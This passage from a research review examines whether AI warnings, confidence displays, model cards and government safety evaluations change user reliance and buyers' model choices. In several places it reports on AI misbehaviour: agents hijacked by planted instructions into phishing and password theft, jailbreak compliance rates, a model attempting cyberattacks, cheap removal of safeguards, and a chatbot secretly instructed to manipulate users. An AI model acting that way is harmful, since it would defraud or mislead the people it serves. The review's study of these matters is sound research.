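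This result is encouraging but fragile. The fall in under-reliance was not significant on its own. Bo and colleagues compared these ratios for three kinds of cue, on the LSAT questions and on the jars under three definitions of reliance. Only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, so it may be a fluke. On the jars, neither of the disclaimer's effects in the table was significant. But under the strictest definition, which counted people as relying on the advice only if they adopted it almost completely, the disclaimer significantly lowered over-reliance, from 32% to 21%. Under-reliance rose from 53% to 61%, but not significantly. The disclaimer did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task.

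If the LSAT result is real, it may be because participants could reread the argument and find the flaw in bad advice. In the jellybean task, participants couldn't count the jellybeans hidden behind others, so a reminder to verify could make them more cautious but could hardly help them tell good advice from bad.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer appeared in ordinary type, in bold, in a banner at the top or not at all. These differences had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This measure is hard to trust, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. The highest rating, for the bold version, was only 3.40.

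One participant told Todkar that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Trust also rose when Ventura and colleagues disclosed the limits of a skin-cancer system, so it's plausible that disclaimers can increase trust. But Todkar collected only ratings and didn't assess how much trust each paragraph deserved, so the study can't support its subtitle's claim that disclaimers "create overconfidence".

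In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments in which AI systems gave people false information. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI.

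### Doubts in words and numbers

In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI system expresses doubt in its answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the system expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because people followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

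Other small changes in wording can affect reliance more than most developers would expect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% relied on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on one that began "I'm quite sure it's". Only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

People roughly agree on how to rank expressions of uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 such expressions, and their average estimates rose steadily as the expressions became more confident. A developer could therefore choose phrases by testing them on readers.

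Uncertainty phrases also need to match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and compared their estimates with the model's internal confidence and its real accuracy. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

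This is the best evidence here that a calibrated display can do what a disclaimer can't. But it covers only what people believed about the answers, not whether they followed them, so it gives no separate figures for over-reliance and under-reliance.

Confidence percentages avoid the ambiguity of phrases like "pretty sure", but people disagree about what they measure. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about these percentages. Some thought the percentage was the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions,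 complained that they didn't know how the system had arrived at its uncertainty values.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or sources. These cues had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Similarly, people in the speed-dating experiment gave less weight to a stated accuracy figure once they had seen how the model performed. Because Warren and colleagues gave each person only one answer, their experiment can't show whether people would learn over time to use such cues to tell good answers from bad ones.

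### Why highlighting did badly

The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment varied with the answer, but it did no better than the disclaimer. On the LSAT questions, highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, from 56% to 38%. Under-reliance rose from 34% to 48%, but not significantly. On the jar task, highlighting had little effect under the definition used in the table, but it significantly raised under-reliance under the strictest definition, from 53% to 70%.

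If both LSAT changes are real, highlighting has the same weakness as a general warning and does more harm as systems get better. In 100 disagreements with an AI that is right in 50 of them, highlighting would prevent 9 cases of over-reliance and cause 7 of under-reliance. If the AI were right in 80, highlighting would prevent about 4 cases of over-reliance and cause about 11 of under-reliance.

The highlighting method probably explains much of the poor results. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Bo and colleagues coloured a word pink if its probability was below roughly 61% and red if it was below roughly 37%. A low probability may reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it may also mean that a synonym would have fit equally well, such as "big" instead of "large". Participants knew what the colours stood for but not how the researchers had chosen which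 words to highlight. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and on the LSAT questions their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow it than after right ones.

The experiment is weak evidence against calibrated displays, because nobody had shown that the colours marked the mistakes. It is stronger evidence that developers shouldn't assume that displaying an unvalidated confidence signal will help. Other designs have done better. Bo and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting reduced over-reliance when people used an AI to search for information. Warren and colleagues cite one in which programmers finished faster when the display marked the code they would probably need to edit, which is closer to what a programmer wants to know.

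### Lower trust without less reliance

Several of these studies measured attitudes, so it matters whether people who trust a system less also follow it less. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about exploring Mars, and could question a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, the chatbot gave ordinary citations. For the other, they used the PaperTrail interface, which splits the chatbot's answers into separate claims, marks those the papers don't support, and lists claims in the papers that the chatbot left out.

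Participants trusted the chatbot significantly less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations (an average of 3.68 against 4.22 out of 7). They edited the drafts about as much either way, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations on a scale where 1 means an untouched draft. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the chatbot more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was close to zero (0.06).

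The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a moderate change in reliance. The measure is also crude, because it counts changed words whether or not they improved the text. A researcher who checked every claim, found them all correct and left the draft alone would look completely reliant. One participant made no edits and spent the time asking questions to verify the chatbot's answers. Nobody scored the drafts for errors, so the results don't show whether PaperTrail changed over-reliance or under-reliance.

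The gap between opinions and intentions was smaller in a larger experiment on manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful choices, such as risky financial decisions. About half used DISARM, an interface that flagged manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden motive.

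| Measure | Difference with DISARM, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Rating of the AI as ethical | −0.85 |
| Trust in its good intentions | −0.84 |
| Rating of the AI as reliable | −0.78 |
| Intention to act on its advice | −0.52 |
| Shift in belief towards its hidden goal | −0.50 |

People's intention to follow the AI fell considerably, though their opinions of it changed more. On a scale from 0 to 100, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. These measures don't capture behaviour, since nobody had to invest money or do anything else the chatbot recommended.

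Before each reply, the chatbot in DISARM recorded which tactic it planned to use, and the interface took its flags from these records, which real products don't have. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human judges, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The interface also began with a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that general warning from the effect of the flags. No one talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment also can't show whether such warnings make people reject good advice.

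### Habituation and effort

A common and plausible explanation for weak warnings is habituation, in which people stop noticing a message they see every day. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. But these experiments hardly test habituation, because Kıyak's students judged only three cases, Bo's participants answered four questions and Todkar's rated about ten paragraphs. The medical students may have seen ChatGPT's real warning many times, whereas Bo and colleagues wrote a new one. That difference could help explain why only the new warning seemed to work, but so could the students' low opinion of ChatGPT. A proper test would follow the same users for weeks.

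Users could also become habituated to a display that varies if it gives too many false alarms. Even accurate warnings can become tiresome. When Smith and colleagues tested an early version of DISARM, most participants wanted to continue their conversations without repeated interruptions.

There is more direct evidence that effort mattered. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked the NASA participants to aim for about 20 minutes per draft, and more than half mentioned time pressure. One wrote that the time limit made them rely on the AI more and check less. PaperTrail was also slow and cluttered, and participants rated it as significantly harder to use than ordinary citations.

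Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's answers. People who repeated more of it tended to skip the instructions and copy whole passages. Some hesitated over a false answer and asked about it but accepted it anyway, so a warning that only made people hesitate would not have been enough for them. The study found a correlation, so it can't prove that easier checking would have helped.

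Making people work harder to use advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A fourth group in Bo and colleagues' experiment read advice that led towards an answer without stating it. In the jar task, they had to finish the calculation themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, over-reliance fell from 85% to 57%, but under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%. Many people apparently ignored good advice because using it took too much effort.

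Cues that make answers easier to check look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues in which explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often, while links to sources reduced over-reliance. Using links still takes effort, and Warren and colleagues note that people often don't click them. Their interviewees preferred to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim.

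### Reports that people read in advance

A system card, like a disclaimer, stays the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong. A clerk who read last month that a model sometimes invents references still has to decide whether today's reference is real. The experiments on disclaimers give no reason to expect that a general statement about errors, deep in a long report, will improve that decision.

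They are a poor guide to the effects of more specific findings, however. The medical students learned nothing new from "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and many participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* checked the AI's answers even without an uncertainty display because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. A system card can identify where a model makes mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of the situations where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. If a lawyer reads in a system card that a model is good at summarising contracts but often gets dates wrong, they can check only the dates. The card then works roughly like a warning that varies with the answer.

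Those descriptions were short and people used them straight away, but even long preparation doesn't fully protect people from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may still have prevented some mistakes.

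Unlike these participants, a purchasing department can spend weeks on a decision and doesn't have to judge individual answers. Weak effects on users are therefore poor evidence of whether a report changes what an organisation buys.

Deployers could also use a report to decide which cues to show their staff. They would need to know how often answers a model marks as 90% certain are right, preferably on tasks like their own. A hospital with that figure could display the model's confidence only if it was well calibrated, and its nurses would benefit without reading the report.

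## Field data on which models people choose

In October 2022, the minority of Hugging Face models that had a model card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards may attract users, or developers of popular models may put more effort into documentation. To find out, Liang and colleagues added cards to some models and tracked their downloads.

### Adding cards to 42 models

The researchers took the 5,000 most downloaded models and kept those created in 2021 or 2022 that had no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 of these models, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 a week later. As controls, they randomly chose 92 models that met the same conditions and left them unchanged.

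The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload. To separate the effect of the cards from other changes over the same period, such as the growth of Hugging Face, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the models with new cards. If downloads rose by 10% for models with new cards and 4% for controls, the estimated effect would be six percentage points.

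So that the most popular models would not dominate the result, they divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the upload. They then fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's downloads on this scale. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before. Both groups average 1 before the upload, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0. Average downloads change by β₂ for the controls and by β₂ + β₃ for the models that received a card, so β₃ is the estimated effect of the cards.

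| | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | Not significant (p = 0.30) |

In the first batch, β₃ is about −0.2 percentage points, which is effectively zero. In the second batch, downloads rose significantly more than they did for the controls (p = 0.01). Across all 42 models, downloads rose by an average of about 12%, but the 16 models in the second batch account for about nine-tenths of that increase.

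Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models over the holiday. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through the same holiday. It could explain the difference between the batches only if it made people respond less to cards, and much more so in the first batch.

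A few unusual models could explain the result better. The second batch's interval is five times as wide as the first's, and the batch's smaller size explains little of that difference. Downloads must have varied about four times as much from model to model in the second batch, which would happen if a few models' downloads jumped for reasons specific to those models, such as a popular tutorial. In a group of 16, one model whose downloads quadrupled would raise the average change by about 19 percentage points.

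The method also assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without the cards. The controls were similar in age and popularity, but the paper doesn't report assigning cards to models at random. If the employee preferred models that were easy to document, those models may also have been easier to use or already gaining attention. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

Even if the 29% rise is reliable, it shows only that more people or automated programs downloaded the models. Each new card described several things, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the limitations section. For example, a programmer may have downloaded a model because the card explained how to run it. The experiment is modest evidence that documentation can increase adoption, but it doesn't show that people used the models more carefully.

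### Chinese models after unfavourable tests

If published safety results affect the market, a very bad result should reduce a model's use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models and has published several such results about Chinese models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, agents hijacked this way sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests,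 compared with 8% for the American models.

These figures are easier to understand than most results in a system card, and they came from a government body with no model to sell. But the adoption figures CAISI published with its evaluations can't show how people responded, because they cover downloads made before publication.

| Model | Date of evaluation | Safety or security finding | Adoption figure in the evaluation |
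|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models | DeepSeek downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, with no hijacking or jailbreak results | After a month, under 5% of the downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss at the same age |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks | None |

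CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, an unfavourable review and reported that it had few downloads. Someone could easily misread the low figure as an effect of the review, but those downloads came before it.

The Kimi K3 evaluation had better timing. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model's weights public, so buyers could have read it before downloading the model. But the results may have given security companies a reason to use Kimi K3, since it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

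Later figures show that Chinese models as a group remained popular. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other model family, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. In November 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). These totals are a poor test of CAISI's influence, because a company that switched from DeepSeek to Qwen after reading the evaluation would not change the Chinese share.

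### Why companies choose them

The committees' Republican chairmen investigated three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen concluded that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, are easy to customise and work well.

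Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and running costs for each. It said replacing one of them could take six months, but that it could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately. The difficulty of switching therefore doesn't explain why DoorDash kept most of them.

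DoorDash also ran its own tests. According to *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said in July 2026 that adding Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to the company's code-review system had worked better than using American models alone. The company probably learns more about performance from a test on its own code than from any public benchmark.

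A company could believe CAISI's evaluation, take safety seriously and still have good reasons to keep the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it sends less data to China, as the committees acknowledged, and can add its own safeguards. A model that is easy to jailbreak is less dangerous in an internal code-review tool than in a public chatbot, though hijacking could still be a risk if an attacker hid instructions in the code.

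Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes a harsher view, telling Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security and safety to reduce their upfront costs. The House inquiry can't settle the disagreement because it examined only companies that had adopted Chinese models, so it would have missed any that avoided them after reading about the hijacking tests.

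CAISI's evaluations also include cost comparisons that could encourage purchases. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which should have weakened the case for DeepSeek. But in 2026 it found the newer DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A buyer who cared mainly about price could have taken the second evaluation as a reason to choose DeepSeek.

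Some users couldn't have applied the results because they didn't know which model their product was built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor editor, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer discovered it. Until then, a programmer who had read every evaluation of Moonshot's models would not have known that they were relevant to Cursor. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, which would help with this problem whatever one thinks of Chinese AI.

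### Bans based on origin

Governments and companies have also restricted Chinese models, but the best-known restrictions came before CAISI's first evaluation. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot because the company had not adequately explained how it handled personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices the following month, citing security risks. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that employees could not use the DeepSeek app because their data might go to China and propaganda might influence the answers. Microsoft still offered customers a DeepSeek model on its own cloud service, partly on the basis of what it described as rigorous safety testing.

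The House inquiry also began with the models' Chinese origin. When the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026, they cited data security, censorship and the alleged copying of American models, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They also used some evidence about how models behave. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* reports that the letter to Airbnb cited the China committee's own study of DeepSeek, and the chairmen's final report includes security test results.

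Their main proposed restriction, however, doesn't depend on a model's test results. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk jobs in critical infrastructure. Only Chinese models would need a waiver, however well or badly any model did on security tests. One of their test results is also a weak argument for a rule based on origin. Someone reduced the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, but people can also remove safeguards from American models whose weights are public.

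It is hard to separate the influence of a model's test results from that of its country of origin. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". If a government agency had stopped using DeepSeek the next day, it could have been responding to the reported hijacking rate or to Lutnick's statement.

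The chairmen compare Chinese AI to equipment from the telecoms company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. This suggests a warning may do little when the buyer saves money and much of the risk falls on the country as a whole.

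Test results could have more influence if agencies had to consider them before buying AI, even if few officials would have looked for them on their own. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement.

### What consumers choose and value

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. For coding, however, Claude's share was 33% and ChatGPT's was 39%. People apparently choose different assistants for different tasks, so a study of overall market share could miss a response to safety results that concerned only one kind of task.

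DeepSeek was the main assistant for 0.6% of users. The American assistant Perplexity had almost the same figures, so DeepSeek's low share may not be a reaction to its security problems.

| | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% |

For both products, about 22% of those who had heard of it had used it in the past month. DeepSeek may have lost some users over security and gained others because it was cheap, but its low share alone is not evidence that consumers avoided it because of security concerns.

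Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, but far more people mainly used ChatGPT. Among Claude users, 76% placed it in their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. Among people who had heard of each assistant but didn't use it, 54% placed ChatGPT in their top three and 60% placed Gemini there. If Anthropic's long safety reports have improved its reputation with the general public, the effect is too small to outweigh the other companies' fame.

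Zou also ran an experiment in which participants chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how much each feature changed a plan's appeal, then divided that by the effect of a one-dollar price increase to get the feature's monthly value in dollars. Avoiding human review was worth $11.20, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46 and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

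Consumers may therefore respond to facts about a company's practices when those facts appear next to the price. Outside the experiment, about 60% of respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, though more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their data. People who knew the policy used more privacy tools, by about a third of a tool on average, after Zou adjusted for their level of concern and other differences. Knowing the policy may have led them to use more tools, but people who look for privacy tools may also be the ones who read the policy.

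None of the plans included a safety test result, so the experiment can't show what people would pay for a model that resists jailbreaks. No one had to pay for a plan, and Zou cautions that the dollar values are not market prices. Consumers might also value resistance to jailbreaks less than privacy, because privacy benefits the person paying for it and resistance to jailbreaks mostly protects other people.

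### A design that could isolate disclosure

These market figures do not show what would have happened if the evaluations had not been published. Prices, abilities and rival products changed throughout the period, and every buyer could read CAISI's evaluations on the same day, so there is no comparison group without access to them. CAISI also tends to evaluate prominent new models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Evaluations may therefore appear when interest in a model is growing, which could hide a deterrent effect.

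Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and run it for years, or use it through another company's service without downloading it. Spending figures also miss a lot of use, since Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to Chinese developers.

A better study would use an online marketplace where businesses choose models. The marketplace could randomly assign each business to one of three versions of the same page: no model card, a card without safety results and limitations, or the full card. Comparing the choices of the last two groups would show the effect of the safety information, while comparing the first two would show how much people like clear instructions.

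Randomising businesses would be better than randomising models, because models compete with one another. If a new model card draws 100 downloads away from a control model, the model with the card gains 100 and the control loses 100, so the comparison shows a gap of 200 even though total downloads haven't changed. Competition probably mattered little for Liang and colleagues, who studied a small fraction of Hugging Face, but it could badly distort a study of a few leading models.

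A study that randomised models would need many more of them. Judging by the spread in Liang and colleagues' results, it would need roughly 60 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in downloads if downloads varied as little as in the first batch, and roughly 900 if they varied as much as in the second.

Researchers would also need to follow the businesses after they chose a model. With permission, they could record whether a business required human approval for risky actions, and plant known errors to see how many its staff caught. They could also check whether businesses responded to the results relevant to their own use. A company building an agent that reads strangers' emails should care much more about a high hijacking rate than a company using the model to summarise its own documents. If both avoided the model equally, they were probably reacting to its general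 reputation or its nationality rather than the test result.

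## What buyers and deployers say they use

Since 2022, several research teams have asked AI evaluators, software developers and government buyers what they look for before they rely on a system. The studies were small, with six to thirty participants each, and many participants volunteered or were recruited through the researchers' own contacts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people use or ignore a document than of how often they do so.

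### The facts that readers miss

Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff from nine organisations between February and April 2026 to design a better format for reporting test results. They recruited participants through their own networks. They probably conducted twelve interviews, the number given in the paper's methods section, since its table also lists twelve participants, although the abstract gives the number as ten.

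When these people read a test result, they tried to judge whether they knew enough about it to base a decision on it. Four kinds of missing information made that difficult.

| What readers often couldn't find out | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| The settings needed to repeat the test | Nearly all technical participants and most policy participants |
| What the test measures, how it is scored and where it falls short | Mainly policy participants |
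| Whether the developer or an outsider ran it | All policy participants |
| Whether two scores came from comparable tests | Both groups |

Three organisations have published scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A buyer comparing GPT-5 with a model that scored 92% could rank either one first, depending on which source they found.

Policy participants also had little time and wanted a plain statement of what a result meant. But nearly everyone in the study runs, interprets or studies AI tests, and none bought software for an organisation like a hospital or a bank. A purchasing officer might never ask about settings. Participants praised the new format, though they were talking to its designers.

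Hugging Face's 2022 *User Studies* covers eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant. They ranked the sections of a model card by which they would look at first, and "Bias, Risks and Limitations" came second. They also found it one of the hardest sections to write, which may help explain why so few cards on Hugging Face had a limitations section.

The high ranking means less than it might, because respondents read the sections in close to the order the survey had listed them. When Hugging Face asked respondents what they needed to know about a model, three mentioned its task, two mentioned its training data and two mentioned the code for running it. Apparently only one mentioned bias and limitations.

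Four of the ten experts recruited for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) had not heard of model cards, though all ten had dealt with some kind of AI documentation. More would probably know of model cards now. The study recruited these experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics through personal connections and cold emails. One of the six who knew of model cards, who led work on AI ethics, said that even a well-formatted card with definitions would not be very useful unless it explained why the results mattered.

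### Labels compared with model cards

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 practitioners who answered an open call on mailing lists and social media and received €15 each. Eleven had trained models on their own data, four only used AI services and one was a beginner. The researchers showed them labels, designed like the European Union's energy labels, that graded two image-recognition models on accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness. The labels left out most of what a safety evaluation covers.

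Participants then saw other documents about one of the models, including a model card, a research paper and a blog article. They found the label by far the quickest to use, and one software developer said it would let him decide immediately. Several still wanted the longer documents for detail. One researcher said all the formats were necessary because they serve different readers.

The labels were also easy to misread. "Robustness" measured how well the model handles images altered to fool it, but one participant thought it meant that the model rarely makes things up. If people who work with AI make this mistake, a school or a small business probably would too, and would then feel more confident for the wrong reason.

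Participants disagreed about who should issue labels. An independent third party was the most popular idea, but participants struggled to name one. One said a university's stamp would make a label more trustworthy. Nearly half worried about bias, for instance that someone might bribe the issuer or that companies might game the process, which one participant said had happened with organic food. Some preferred open software that would let anyone check a grade. These doubts are consistent with the label experiments in which a seal's effect depended on trust in its issuer.

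### Why stated preferences are weak evidence

Participants who discussed how well an AI system should perform talked mostly about the quality of its predictions before Fischer and colleagues showed them a label. After seeing the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy, 20 times each. Fischer and colleagues conclude that labels direct people's attention. But the interviewers had also just asked how important each item on the label was. People rarely tell an interviewer that the subject of the interview doesn't matter, so researchers who ask about safety documents will probably hear that the documents are important.

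Recruitment adds to the problem. Suppose one city in ten reads vendors' documents closely, and these cities are five times as likely as the others to know the researchers or answer their emails. About 36% of the cities in the study would then be close readers, even if everyone told the truth.

Accounts of particular purchases are more useful than rankings of what people value. Employees have little reason to invent a story about buying a tool without asking how accurate it was. The best accounts come from US local government.

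### How American cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). They started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in others. Seven of the eight cities they invited took part. The sample leans towards large cities. Most participants worked in information technology or innovation departments, so the study provides little evidence about the police officers and clerks who use the tools.

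In a formal purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, vendors answer its questions, and a committee scores the answers. Cities that want AI documents usually ask for them at this stage. Some have added questions from the AI FactSheet, a form written by a group of state and local governments called the GovAI Coalition. The form covers training data, test conditions and performance, among other things.

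A procurement specialist, called Liz in the study, showed the researchers the scoring system used for a past technology purchase. Ten employees had rated each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors to invite for a demonstration.

A vendor can give a bad answer under this kind of system and still win. Suppose one of seven equally weighted criteria is AI documentation, and a vendor that leaves the AI questions blank scores 1 on it instead of 15. If that vendor beats a more open rival by three points on each of the other six criteria, it gains 18 points, which outweighs the 14 it lost.

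Missing documents matter more when a city requires them before buying. Rebecca, an IT director, worked in a city that required an AI review before any purchase. She turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

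Vendors often refused to disclose information, citing intellectual property when cities asked for accuracy figures by demographic group or whether a model's training data included copyrighted material. Rebecca treated the refusal as bad news, as the unraveling argument assumes buyers will. Reviewers elsewhere may have been just as suspicious, but they didn't make the final decision. A vendor can therefore lose little by refusing, even when reviewers correctly take the refusal as a bad sign.

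Even full answers from vendors didn't always help. Jennifer, who works on privacy, said her department asked vendors for statistics such as R-squared, which measures how well a model's predictions fit the data, but didn't know what value would be good enough. Staff in smaller cities were often unsure what to ask. One participant's team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give people false information.

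Many AI tools never go through a formal purchase.

| How the city gets the tool | What happens to requests for AI documents |
|---|---|
| Request for proposals | The city can put AI questions in the request and AI terms in the contract |
| Joining another government's contract | The city often accepts the existing terms |
| Purchasing card, free service or donation | The city usually accepts the vendor's standard terms, and its AI specialists may not know about the tool |
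| New AI feature in software the city already uses | The city has already signed, and the vendor may not let it switch the feature off |

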